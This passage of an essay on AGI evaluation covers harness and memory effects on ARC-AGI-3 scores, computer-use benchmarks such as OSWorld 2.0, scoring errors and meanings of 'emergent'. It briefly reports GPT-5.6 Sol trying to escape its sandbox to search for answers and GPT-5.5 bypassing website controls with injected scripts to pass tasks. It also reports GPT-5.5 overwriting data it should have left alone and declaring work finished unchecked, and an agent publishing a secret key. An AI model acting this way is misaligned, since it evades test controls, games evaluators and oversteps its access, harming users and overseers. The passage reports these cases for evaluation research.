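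Whether abilities can replace each other probably depends on the task. In *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) point out that a person who forgets to do things can get by with careful planning, but someone with excellent spatial reasoning can't drive well without having learned and retained the movements. They rate AI systems for particular kinds of work with a generalised mean, weighting each ability by how important 410 employees considered it. They choose the geometric mean as a compromise. Whether performance on real tasks follows such a rule is a question they leave for later research.

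The strongest argument for allowing some compensation is that scoring without it would misjudge people. Under the minimum rule, a deaf person with full marks in everything else would score zero. Dividing abilities more finely makes this worse, because it creates more categories in which someone can score zero. GPT-5 earned 60% for auditory processing, with full marks for transcribing speech but none for rhythm, musical judgement or rhyming sounds. When Fourati applied the geometric mean within that domain, the result fell almost to zero. A person who understands every word but can't keep a beat has more hearing ability than that score implies.

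A strict rule also assumes that every item on the list is essential. In the set of 17 benchmarks, GPT-5.1's lowest score was 1%, on very hard mathematics competition problems. Most people would do no better, so the score isn't evidence that the model lacks human generality. A lack of long-term memory does count as evidence, because almost everyone has long-term memory and much of ordinary life depends on it.

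Unevenness also matters to users because a system that is very good on average can still be hard to use if people can't tell where it will fail. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) cites an experiment in which AI helped management consultants with some realistic tasks and made their work worse on others that looked similar. None of the means measures how predictable a system's failures are, so two systems with identical scores can differ in this respect.

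Separate minimum scores, or gates, deal with most of these problems better than a stricter average. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) proposes a threshold for every family of abilities, such as memory or social interaction, and scores each family by the system's worst result among its sets of tests. A system that scores 90, 85 and 40 on three sets of memory tests would get 40 for memory. With a gate of 50 in every domain, A would pass and B and C would fail, so one extra point would not raise a score from 0 to 52. Above the gates, an ordinary average could let strong mathematics make up for mediocre writing, as people's strengths make up for their weaknesses.

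Gates for human-level generality should cover abilities that nearly all adults have and use constantly, at a level most adults would pass. People will still disagree about some of them. A gate for hearing is hard to defend as a requirement for general intelligence because it would exclude deaf people, as well as systems that communicate perfectly well in text. A gate for remembering new information from one day to the next is much easier to defend, provided the testers have decided whether written notes count as memory.

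## Deciding which tools and memory aids may count

A system may be bad at arithmetic without a calculator, or forget a customer's name unless it can search a file. Before testing such a system for AGI, testers have to decide whether to judge the model alone or together with the software around it. Whether written notes count as memory is part of that decision.

### How a tool call works

A language model can't run a program or search the web by itself. It can only write a request, and the harness does the rest:

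1. The harness sends the model the task, a description of the available tools, and a record of what has happened so far.
2. The model writes a request in a fixed format. It names a tool and supplies whatever the tool needs, such as the words to search for.
3. The harness checks the request and runs the tool.
4. The harness adds the result to the record and sends it back to the model, which either makes another request or gives its final answer.

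A move in an ARC-AGI-3 game works the same way. According to ARC Prize's *Benchmarking Tooling (BETA)*, a model clicks on a cell by writing a line with "ACTION6" and two whole numbers from 0 to 63 for the cell's position. If the line is badly formed, the harness has the model try again. Otherwise it makes the move and returns the new grid.

The model itself keeps nothing from one request to the next. It can use an earlier observation only if the harness supplies it again, and its context window limits how much it can take in at once. In a long task, the harness eventually has to drop or shorten something, and that choice determines what the model can remember.

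*Code as Agent Harness* (2026) divides such a system into abilities inside the model, infrastructure that developers supply, and code that the agent writes for itself as it works. The abilities and the infrastructure are hard to separate completely. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026), which studied 35 harness releases with the model held constant, notes that developers reportedly train some models for use with a particular harness. It adds that a harness update can change an agent's tools, its memory and when it ends a task, without any change to the model.

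### What each harness keeps

OpenAI's models write private reasoning before each move. In July 2026, ARC Prize's harness discarded this reasoning as soon as the model had moved. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again every turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, enough for at most about 40 grids of 4,096 cells each, the harness also began deleting the oldest messages.

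OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports how GPT-5.6 Sol performed after the company changed both settings. OpenAI kept the model's private reasoning and, instead of deleting old messages, used compaction, which condenses a long conversation into a summary. Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, much closer to the 48% that OpenAI estimates the average human tester scored, based on the published game logs. Sol also wrote only about a sixth as many tokens, the small chunks of text that models read and write, partly because it no longer had to interpret the game from scratch before every move. OpenAI doesn't report how much each setting contributed to the higher score.

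ARC Prize now reports results from two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and lets the model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features designed by the model's own developer, which for GPT-6 Astra means preserved reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize tested Astra with both at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model thinks before it acts. These are the results on the semi-private games, which ARC Prize shows only to the companies whose models it tests, with costs rounded to the nearest $100:

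| Reasoning effort | Score: Standard | Score: Adapter | Cost: Standard | Cost: Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

The two best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort levels. When effort was the same, the adapter added 36 points at max, 45 at high and 80 at low. More reasoning generally helped a great deal with the Standard harness, although Astra did better with no reasoning than with a little. It made hardly any difference with the adapter. ARC Prize runs each setting only once, so the gap between 98.4% and 99.9% may be chance.

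The adapter raised the score from 35.2% to 96.7% even with reasoning effort set to none, when there should be little private reasoning to preserve. Most of that gain probably came from how the adapter handles the rest of the conversation.

Running Astra with the adapter also cost less at every level of reasoning effort. On games that Astra solved with both harnesses at the same effort level, it used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter and finished about 3.7 times faster. Its cost with the adapter fell steadily as reasoning effort rose, probably because a model that understands a game wastes fewer moves. Even so, all twelve runs cost more than the $10,000 limit in ARC Prize's testing policy.

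### Comparing scores across models

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave Astra's score as 99.9%. News reports compared this with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness on the semi-private games. TNW, a technology news site, had also made this comparison, and corrected it in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* to 62.7% against 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement in less than two months.

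OpenAI's July comparison had a similar problem. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the company ranked Sol's score of 38.3% above the 30.2% scored by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. But Sol's score came from the public games with OpenAI's preferred settings, while Opus 5's came from the semi-private games with ARC Prize's harness. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) adds that a short testing window allowed a run at only one effort level.

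ARC Prize's summary page, *Results*, lists one ARC-AGI-3 score for each model release without naming the harness. The 99.95% listed for GPT-6 can only be the adapter result. The table below adds the harness where ARC Prize or news reports have identified it.

| Model | Release listed in 2026 | Score | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | Standard |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | Standard |
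| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | Standard |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 99.9% | Provider Adapter |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | September | 72.4% | Not named |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | September | 96.4% | Not named |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 97.5% | Not named |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 97.7% | Not named |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November | 99.1% | Not named |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 100% | Provider Adapter |

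*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) identifies the harness for GPT-6.2 Astra. The other scores above 95% probably also came from using an adapter, since Astra scored far below that level without one in September. Even so, the adapters differ because each uses a different company's memory features. The table is good evidence that several companies now have systems that can learn these games, but poor evidence about which of their models is best.

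### Programs that a model writes for itself

ARC Prize also tried Astra in a third set-up, a harness called PRO-LONG, in which the model works as a coding agent. It can run programs in a sandbox, a closed-off computer, and consult a log of the game. *PRO-LONG* (2026) reports that on the public games, with a limit of 500 moves, models using this simple harness came within two to four points of the strongest earlier harness at about a fifth of the token cost.

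Astra built a different set of tools for each game. For a maze with guards and moving patrols, it first wrote a program to find routes, then one that included the rules of combat, then one that predicted where the patrols would go. Another program compared the predictions with what happened on the screen. ARC Prize treats such results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the people who set the human baseline had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad.

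The developer Jeremy Berman tested Claude Opus 5 with a similar set-up, according to 凤凰网科技's *Opus 5通关ARC-AGI-3！Harness正在变成捆住模型的绳子* (2026), a Chinese news report. He gave the model a general coding environment, a command for making moves and a log, but no advice on how to play. It scored 96.2% on the public games and finished 24 of the 25 on its first attempt. It wrote 269 programs during the run, including simulators of nine games. The run cost only about $540, or $22 a game, because a program can check thousands of possible moves without further reasoning by the model.

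Berman's set-up also showed why examiners need to control what a sandbox can reach. His run of GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.7%, but in 7 of the 25 sessions the model tried to get out of the sandbox and look for answers online. Opus 5 never tried this, and ARC Prize found no sign that Astra did.

Opus 5 and Astra deserve some credit for these programs, because they had to understand a game well enough to describe its rules in code. But the computer then did the searching, quickly and without mistakes, so the scores no longer measure how well the models can plan unaided.

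It is harder to give the model credit when someone else has supplied the method. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that has the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against past moves, and use it to plan. The researchers chose this method, whereas Opus 5 came up with its own. Their score of about 99% also combines results from two models. Claude Opus 4.8 played every game, the stronger Claude Fable 5 replayed those with a score below 80, and the higher score counted. The human players had only one attempt at each game.

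A memory aid can even contain the solution. Agno, which makes software for building agents, gave the small model Gemini 3.7 Flash notes that GPT-5.6 had written about the games. Gemini's score rose from 37% to 96%. This is a sensible way for a business to save money, but in a test of learning, most of the credit for the improvement should go to GPT-5.6.

### A common interface or the system as sold

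ARC Prize favors a minimal harness mainly because it wants the benchmark to measure the model's intelligence, not that of the people who built software for a particular test. The hand-made strategy that earned Claude Opus 4.6 about 97% on one game didn't help on an unfamiliar one, where the model scored zero, according to The Decoder. A common interface also makes it possible to compare models from different companies and lets examiners read the notes a model carries forward, whereas they cannot read the reasoning that the adapter preserves for Astra.

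ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness. This is reasonable, because an intelligent agent that knows it will have only its notes should write good ones. Astra's notes were very good, and it invented a compact shorthand for them. A typical note recorded the turn number, the player's position and direction, and that the player was carrying nothing. Astra still failed to finish many games efficiently, which suggests a weakness in choosing what to write down or in using it later.

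OpenAI replies that a minimal harness is not neutral. It trains its models to use their earlier reasoning, which they can access in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding product. A harness that deletes this reasoning therefore tests the models under conditions that hardly any customer would use. OpenAI benefits if other testers adopt its settings, but ARC Prize's later runs with Astra confirmed that such settings have a large effect.

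Chollet largely accepted the point. He would still bar harnesses that developers build specifically for the benchmark or that contain knowledge of its format. He would allow general features available to every customer, provided testers report the settings and the cost. The rule is workable, although outsiders may find it hard to tell whether a company developed a "general" feature with a famous benchmark in mind.

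The adapter is the fairer of ARC Prize's two harnesses for comparing models with people. The human players remembered their plans from one move to the next, and would have done much worse if they had forgotten them. The match isn't perfect, since a model can have an exact record of recent grids, unlike a person, but deleting the model's reasoning makes the comparison less equal.

Astra's near-perfect score depended on the memory features, but also on a model much better than Sol. The adapter contains no strategy for the games, and Sol reached only 38.3% on the public set with similar settings. TNW's headline, which credits the harness and not the model, therefore goes too far.

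### When an aid hides a weakness

The adapter preserves what a model learns during a game, but a high score with it is no evidence that the model will remember anything next week. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that very long inputs can mask a lack of long-term memory. They also argue that search tools hide two problems. The model looks up facts because it can't reliably recall them from training, and it has no lasting memory of its own experiences. Searching a database can supply a fact, but they don't think it can replace a memory that connects new experiences with old ones and changes how the system behaves. They suggest that a real long-term memory might be a module that keeps adjusting the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training.

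One reply is that people rely on aids too. Accountants use spreadsheets, doctors look up doses, and hardly anyone could do a year's work without a calendar. Nobody concludes that an accountant lacks general intelligence because she would be slow without software. On this view, if a machine with a notebook can do everything a person with a notebook can do, it shouldn't matter that the machine relies on the notebook more than the person does.

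This reply is convincing for definitions based on work, because an employer cares whether the accounts are right, and OpenAI's Charter refers to "systems", which can include tools. It is weaker for definitions based on mental abilities. People use notes to extend a memory they already have. An accountant who lost her notebook would still know her clients and remember most of last week, while a model without its files would have to learn these things again. Hendrycks and colleagues are therefore right to turn off external tools when they test memory, though it would be right to leave them on when testing whether a system can do an accountant's job.

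An aid is most misleading when it supplies the ability that a test is supposed to measure. A calculator invalidates a test of mental arithmetic but not one of tax advice. Saved notes are fine in a test of project management, as long as the system wrote them itself and can still find what it needs when they run to thousands of pages.

### Testing with and without aids

For a fair test, the testers should first specify what they are testing, such as a model, a model with its developer's standard memory features, or a finished product. They should fix the harness before the system sees the secret tasks, and publish the harness's code and settings. ARC Prize keeps tools off unless it declares otherwise. It also keeps web search off, because a search could leak its secret games.

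The testers should then run the same model on the same tasks with and without each aid, at the same reasoning effort. Changing one thing at a time would answer questions that the Astra results don't settle, such as how much of the gain came from preserved reasoning and how much from compaction. Repeated runs would show which small differences are real. If the system depends on notes, the testers should also find out who wrote them and run it once starting without any.

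Human testers should have the same aids as the AI system. ARC Prize gives people the same moves as the models, but nobody has published a human baseline for its games with a scratch pad or a code interpreter. A scratch pad would be easy to provide, but a code interpreter is more difficult because most people can't program and would gain nothing from it. Evaluators can then either compare the system with programmers or accept that the result doesn't show how it compares with people who have equal help.

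The report should state the cost, time, tokens and number of attempts for every run. ARC Prize calculates costs from the prices a customer would pay, so others can check them. Cost matters because an aid can make a system look more capable just by giving it more attempts, which makes the run more expensive. Astra's memory features raised its score and lowered the cost, which is a good sign that they removed an obstacle and did not just add computing power.

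## Testing whether a system can operate a computer

Most tools a harness offers a model do one job each, and a developer has to connect them one by one, whereas computer control needs only one connection. The agent sees the screen and uses the mouse and keyboard, and sometimes a command line, so it can use almost any program that an office worker can. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era': OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, suggests that this matters more to businesses right now than the AGI claim, because developers would not have to build a separate link to every application.

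Many people treat computer control as a sign of generality because of this same breadth. A program that books flights through an airline's data service can only book flights, whereas an agent that can operate a screen could also correct a spreadsheet or edit a video without any change to its software. It could even use old company systems that were never designed to connect to other software. But an agent that can operate a program may still do the work badly, just as a person who can find every menu in an engineering package may design a bracket that breaks. A good test therefore has to check the finished work as well as the agent's ability to operate the software.

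### From screenshot to action

Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang (2025), in *OSWorld-Human*, timed each stage of the process in Agent S2, an open-source agent with a typical design:

1. The harness takes a screenshot.
2. A large model plans the next action from the task, the screenshot and the record of earlier steps.
3. A smaller model works out the exact position of the right button or field, which researchers call grounding.
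4. The harness clicks, scrolls or types.
5. The harness takes another screenshot, and the large model checks whether the action had the intended effect.

The agent repeats these steps until it judges the task finished or impossible, or reaches a step limit. Planning and checking took 75% to 94% of the time. Later steps could take three times as long as early ones, because the model had to read a growing history before each action. Double-spacing two paragraphs took an agent 12 minutes, while a typical user needs less than 30 seconds.

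Some harnesses also supply an accessibility tree, a text description of the buttons and fields in a window. Adding the tree to the screenshots does not always help. It cut the number of steps from 49 to 17 in one image-editing task, but raised it from 14 to 50, the maximum allowed, in one spreadsheet task.

Grounding, the ability to locate the right spot on a screen, is no longer one of the main obstacles. ScreenSpot-Pro tests only this ability, in crowded professional programs. OpenAI reports a score of 92.7% for Astra, up from 76.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A model with a perfect score could still fail at every real task if it didn't know what to click next.

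### OSWorld and its human baseline

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known test of computer control. It has 369 tasks in ordinary software, such as a web browser, office suite, email program and image editor. Each task starts from a fixed state, and a script written for that task checks the machine's final state to determine whether the agent succeeded. People completed 72.36% of the tasks. The best model tested completed 12.24%, and failed mainly because it had trouble locating the right items on the screen and didn't know how the programs worked.

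Writing reliable scripts was harder than the researchers expected. They had spent more than 400 hours checking the tasks before release, but other groups still reported about 300 problems over the next 15 months. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes the repair, which took a team of about ten people roughly two months. Some websites had changed or started to block automated visitors. Some instructions were ambiguous, and some scripts rejected correct work. One task, for example, asked for double spacing in two paragraphs with an empty line between them. An agent could reasonably change the spacing of the empty line or leave it alone, and the script should have accepted both. The team mostly corrected the scripts and left the tasks unchanged.

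In July 2025, the best agent completed 60.76% of the repaired tasks. GPT-5.4 passed the human baseline in March 2026 with 75.0%, and Claude Opus 4.8 later reached 83.5%. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% and the top agent at 90.2% as of August.

XLANG Lab took the human baseline from the original study, but the repaired scripts accept some answers that the old ones rejected. People would probably also score higher on the repaired version, so an agent at 75% may not have overtaken them. The case is stronger for an agent at 90%. Even so, the median task takes a person only about two minutes, and tasks rarely involve more than two programs. A high score shows that an agent can carry out short, clearly described operations, which is a useful skill but a small part of most office jobs.

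### The longer workflows of OSWorld 2.0

XLANG Lab released a much harder successor in June 2026. *OSWORLD 2.0* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes 108 workflows, and the median one takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. The workflows include filing an insurance claim, editing a video to match an example, and rebuilding a machine part from an engineering drawing. About two-thirds require at least two programs or websites. To keep conditions stable, the researchers built their own versions of 31 websites, including an email service, a bank and a team chat.

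The instructions leave out much of the information the agent needs. To file an expense claim, for example, the agent has to find the employee number in an earlier claim. In ten of the workflows, new information also arrives while the agent is working. In one, the agent has to fill in a purchase order according to a manager's rules. Partway through, the manager makes an exception for a camera, raises the limit for hardware from $1,000 to $2,000 and changes the approved supplier. An agent that read the rules only once would fill in the form incorrectly.

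Six workflows require the agent to notice a problem and ask the user about it. A language model plays the user and answers only from facts the researchers gave it. In one workflow, the agent is applying for a student visa document, but the bank certificate shows $12,000 and the programme costs $18,000. Claude Opus 4.7 noticed the gap, stopped and asked for a new certificate.

Changes partway through a task and necessary questions are good tests of judgement, but at most 16 of the 108 workflows include either, so an agent could get a high total score without handling either well. The workflows are also mostly second-hand, because a small group of trained annotators produced about 90% of them after studying tutorials, documentation and online discussions. Only a few came from interviews with people who do the work.

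### Partial scores and finished tasks

The original OSWorld marked each task as a pass or a fail. OSWorld 2.0 divides each workflow into an average of 27 checkpoints, such as whether a form has the right account code. It checks them against the final state of the computer, so the agent can take any route. Programs do most of the checking, and a language model answers yes-or-no questions to decide the rest, which makes up about 12% of the total score.

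If $w_{ij}$ is the weight of checkpoint *j* in task *i*, with the weights in each task adding up to 1, and $c_{ij}$ is 1 for a passed checkpoint and 0 for a failed one, the score for the task is:

$$s_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\,c_{ij}$$

The two headline figures for *n* tasks are then:

$$\text{partial score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i \qquad\qquad \text{binary completion} = \frac{\text{number of tasks with } s_i = 1}{n}$$

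Suppose every workflow had 27 equally weighted checkpoints, and an agent passed 26 of them each time. Its partial score would be 96%, but the share of workflows it fully completed would be zero.

In one case, an agent had to claim a user's costs for attending a conference in San Diego and giving a talk at Stanford. Over 493 steps, it read the travel policy, found the receipts in the user's email and checked them against bank records. It took the employee number from an old claim, wrote a short program to assemble three supporting documents, filled in five lines of expenses and submitted the form. The expense system accepted the claim and gave it a number. But the agent had entered some details of the daily allowance incorrectly and left a few images out of the attachments. It scored 0.76, which counts as unfinished.

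Both figures are useful. The partial score distinguishes this agent from one that never found the receipts, and the user could probably correct the claim much faster than he could write it. Binary completion is the better guide to whether someone can hand over the job without checking the result, since a finance department might well send this claim back.

The choice of measure can also change which model ranks higher. At launch, GPT-5.5 had a slightly higher partial score than Claude Opus 4.7 (49.5% against 48.9%) but finished fewer of the workflows (13.0% against 18.2%). The best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, had a partial score of 54.8% and finished 20.6% of the workflows, at a cost of about $72 each.

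The agent's binary score of 20.6% shows that it was unreliable, but it is hard to say how much less reliable it was than an office worker. People also forget attachments and misread travel policies, and Yuan and colleagues don't report how many of the workflows a typical person would complete with every checkpoint passed. They do report how long the workflows take a skilled person.

### Where the agents went wrong

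The agents could usually click the right button and write working code. According to Yuan and colleagues, they failed mostly because they lost track of the whole job. They dropped requirements from the instructions, missed messages that arrived partway through, and guessed when they should have asked. They also submitted work without checking it properly. Each model in the behaviour analysis spent less than 7% of its effort on recovering from and repairing mistakes.

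Longer workflows gave the agents more chances to make mistakes. GPT-5.5 finished 24% of the workflows that take a person less than 45 minutes, about 17% of those that take 90 to 137 minutes, and none of the 17 that take more than 163 minutes. The other three models in this comparison also finished none of the longest workflows. On the Remote Labor Index, by contrast, success did not fall as projects got longer.

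Even among workflows that take a person less than half an hour, only 11% were easy for the agents and 44% were hard. In one, the agent had to close an advertisement that drifted around a hotel booking page, which a person would do with little difficulty. The agent located the close button correctly in the screenshot, but the advertisement had moved by the time the agent clicked. ARC-AGI-3 could not have revealed this weakness because nothing in its games moves until the player acts.

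Agents failed differently on specialised work. When one tried to rebuild a support bracket from a drawing, it produced a model that looked right but had the wrong dimensions, and scored 0.35. An engineer would know which dimensions mattered and measure them before handing over the file.

An agent can get full marks and still do unacceptable work. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed a machine learning project and published the code as the user had asked. It passed every checkpoint, but the published files included a secret access key that it had seen and ignored. The benchmark records such side effects separately, so they do not lower the completion score. Anyone using the score to decide whether an agent could replace an employee should also check the side effects.

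### Working through the screen or around it

Many agents that operate a computer avoid clicking and typing on the screen like a person when they can. GPT-5.5 worked mainly through code, files or programming interfaces in 77 of the 108 workflows, compared with 15 for Opus 4.7. This is often sensible because an agent can correct a thousand spreadsheet cells faster with a program than with a mouse. But in the purchase-order workflow, GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying file directly and overwrote a row that it should have left alone.

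Sometimes the shortcut removes the difficulty that the test was supposed to measure. GPT-5.5 got full marks on the hotel booking by reading the website's code, finding its hidden commands and calling them directly. In a browser game that tests quick reactions, it passed by inserting a script that watched the screen and pressed the keys. Both results show considerable technical skill, but not that the model can cope with a moving screen. An employer might also object to an agent that gets around a website's normal controls when it is stuck.

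As with ARC-AGI-3, the harness affects the result. *LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) divides the work between three roles. A manager keeps a record of the task and sets one small job at a time, an executor does that job without seeing the whole history, and an auditor inspects the result but can't change it. With this harness, the model Qwen 3.7-Plus finished 8.3% of the OSWorld 2.0 workflows, up from 2.8%. The comparison is inexact because the lower score came from a set-up that allowed one action at a time and the higher one from a mixture of screen control and commands. Opus 4.7 also improved, from 20.0% to 34.3% on a small subset of the workflows. The gains are plausible because the harness supplies a reliable record of the task and a separate check of the work, both of which the agents lacked. They suggest that some of the failures at launch came from the software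 around the models.

### Astra's 72.6% and other later results

OpenAI's launch announcement for Astra reports a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0. The results table labels this a partial score on the "offline set", the workflows that don't need internet access, and OpenAI published no binary score with it. Huxiu's *OpenAI发布GPT-6 Astra，称其具备AGI级能力并开启新时代* (2026), a Chinese report on the launch, called the figure a completion rate, which would mean that Astra finished nearly three-quarters of the workflows, but a partial score doesn't show that.

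Astra's 72.6% is an average of partial marks on long tasks, while the human baseline of 72.36% is the share of much shorter tasks that people finished on the original OSWorld. The similar scores therefore don't show that Astra has reached the human level.

Steel.dev, a site that tracks benchmark results, lists two systems with both kinds of score. The table compares their scores with the best result at launch and those in OpenAI's announcement.

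| System | Partial score | Binary completion | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.8% | 20.6% | All 108 workflows, June release |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.7% | Not given | Offline set, August release |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70.2% | Not given | Offline set, August release |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% | Not given | Offline set, August release |
| Simular Sai | 73.0% | 28.25% | Simular's own agent |
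| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9% | 41.7% | August release with modified tasks and grading |

Sai and Fable 5.1 had partial scores close to Astra's and finished 28% and 42% of the workflows. Astra therefore probably finished well below half, although the different conditions rule out a precise estimate. Yuan and colleagues warn against comparing scores from different releases at all, because corrections to the tasks can change the results.

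Progress was still fast by either measure. Fable 5.1 finished about twice the share of tasks that the best agent had finished in June, although changes to the tasks and grading may account for some of the gain. In OpenAI's simulations, Astra took about 40 minutes per workflow, compared with about 75 for Sol. Sai cost $15.70 per workflow, less than a quarter of what Opus 4.8 had cost at launch.

Epoch AI charts binary completion for the benchmark and keeps the partial score in the accompanying data, which is good practice. Anyone reporting that an agent "scored 73%" on OSWorld 2.0 should specify whether that is the binary completion rate or the partial score, and which release and set of workflows were used.

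### How often the scoring is wrong

Even a binary score depends on the accuracy of the program that assigns it. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) checked 150 attempts that five benchmarks had recorded as failures. Two AI models from different companies reviewed the screenshots, reasoning and actions in every attempt. Two groups of people then independently reviewed 104 of the attempts, including all those on which the models disagreed.

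In 23 of the 150 cases (15.3%, 95% confidence interval 10.4% to 22.0%), the failure was wrongly attributed to the agent. In 16 of these, the agent had done the task but the scoring program rejected the result. In the other seven, the task was impossible or something in the test environment had broken. Another five cases were unclear.

The sample included 57 attempts from OSWorld-Verified, and the verdicts on ten of them (17.5%) were wrong even after the repair. One task asked for the battery percentage of a virtual computer that had no battery. If the same error rate applied to Opus 4.8's failures, its score would rise from 83.5% to about 86%. The true share of wrong verdicts could be larger among strong agents' failures, because strong agents fail fewer of the fair tasks but still can't pass the faulty ones.

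Dong and colleagues did not check any recorded successes, so their results can't show whether the benchmarks' scores are too low overall. Scoring programs can also pass bad work. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, a task asks for the shortest walking route, and a program that checks only the places along the way would also accept a driving route. Such errors can be large, as with the AI judge that was far more lenient than people on the Remote Labor Index. An audit that sampled successes as carefully as failures would show whether the two kinds of error cancel out.

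The audit did not include OSWorld 2.0. Its designers looked for both kinds of error before release, but some remained. In the visa workflow, for example, Opus 4.7 handled the missing money correctly but lost marks because of a scoring fault. Each workflow has about 27 checkpoints, and a single faulty one is enough to make a finished task count as unfinished, but it lowers the partial score only slightly. This is another reason to report both figures.

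### Agents' Last Exam

Agents' Last Exam, another 2026 benchmark, tests agents on long professional tasks with results that examiners can verify. Agents may use commands, files, code, web access and programming interfaces as well as the screen. Graphical software is the main tool in only 34% of the public tasks. OpenAI reports scores of 59.3% for Astra, 55.5% for Claude Opus 5 and 53.6% for Sol. These scores are evidence about professional work done with a computer, but a system could do well on much of the benchmark and still be poor at using a mouse.

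### What computer control shows about generality

These results count least under definitions of AGI based on learning. Developers can train models on recordings of people using familiar programs such as browsers, spreadsheets and image editors. XLANG Lab concluded in 2025 that the leading models succeeded mainly because of large amounts of such data. Skill with these programs does not show that a system can learn a new one, whether the skill was trained directly or emerged without direct training.

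The 22 workflows in OSWorld 2.0 that require following a tutorial or copying the style of earlier work come closer to a test of learning. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 each finished only two of them. A better test would use software that nobody outside the test had seen, and would give people and agents the same manual and the same amount of practice.

If AGI is defined by a list of mental abilities, operating a computer tests several of them at once. The agent has to see small details, keep many facts in mind, plan, and notice its own mistakes. A high score is good evidence that these abilities work together, which separate tests of each one can't show, but a low score is harder to interpret because a weakness in any of them could be the cause. The workflows last only hours, so they don't test whether a system will remember the user's preferences next month.

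Using a screen is a poor requirement for general intelligence, for the same reason that hearing is. Many blind people use computers through software that reads the contents of a window aloud. A fair test of mental abilities would let an agent work from text, unless the aim was to measure vision.

Computer control matters most under definitions of AGI based on work. A system that can't use ordinary software could not do most office jobs by itself or pass Ng's proposed test, however well it reasons. OpenAI's definition, which refers to "highly autonomous systems", nearly requires the ability, at least for work done on a computer. The ability that the benchmarks measure is not enough on its own, because they leave out most of the meetings, negotiations and long-term responsibility that come with a job.

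Binary completion is the figure to use for this purpose. Fable 5.1 fully completed 41.7% of the workflows, so someone would still have to find and correct the rest. The agents tested in June were little help in finding the failures. In 90 of its 108 attempts, GPT-5.5 stopped too early or declared the work done without checking it well enough.

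## Measuring whether an ability is emergent

Models acquire abilities that nobody set out to give them, and people often call these abilities "emergent". But many researchers use the word for abilities that appear suddenly as models get larger, and complexity scientists use it in a third sense. Evidence that an ability is emergent in one sense may not show that it is emergent in another.

### Three meanings of "emergent"

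*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gives the most widely used definition in AI research. Under this definition, an ability is emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the trend in the smaller models' results. Researchers test this by comparing models of different sizes.

Other researchers call an ability emergent if nobody explicitly trained the model to have it. An example is legal reasoning in a model trained only to predict the next word. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig relied on this meaning when they argued in 2023 that AGI had arrived. Testing whether an ability is emergent in this sense requires knowledge of the training data. The ability doesn't have to appear suddenly, so a model's French could improve steadily with size and still qualify.

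In complexity science, emergence is a reorganisation of a system that allows a simpler description which still predicts its behaviour. For example, engineers can predict how water flows through a pipe from a few quantities such as pressure, without tracking molecules. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) argues that AI researchers should use the word this way, and points out that emergence does not require an abrupt change. The physicist Ross McKenzie uses a looser test in *Emergence* (2025), which counts any property that a whole system has and its parts lack. McKenzie adds that nobody has shown suddenness or unpredictability to be necessary or sufficient. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, observes that every ability of a neural network is emergent by a test this loose, because programmers design the training procedure and the abilities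 result from it.

The stricter complexity-science meaning requires evidence from inside the network, which few abilities have. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) describe a good example in their survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*. Yang and colleagues studied how models continue abstract patterns such as ABA. Some parts of the network turn words into abstract variables, others continue the pattern, and others turn the resulting variable back into a word. A simple decoder could read the variable from the network's internal activity with more than 98% accuracy, even for words not used to build the decoder. The older, smaller GPT-2 models had no robust version of the first stage and did badly on the task.

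Havlík (2025) complains in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* that most of the debate misses this deeper kind of emergence. He may be right about what the word "emergence" should mean, but the debate over sudden jumps also concerns the practical question of whether anyone can predict what the next model will be able to do.

### The jump in three-digit addition

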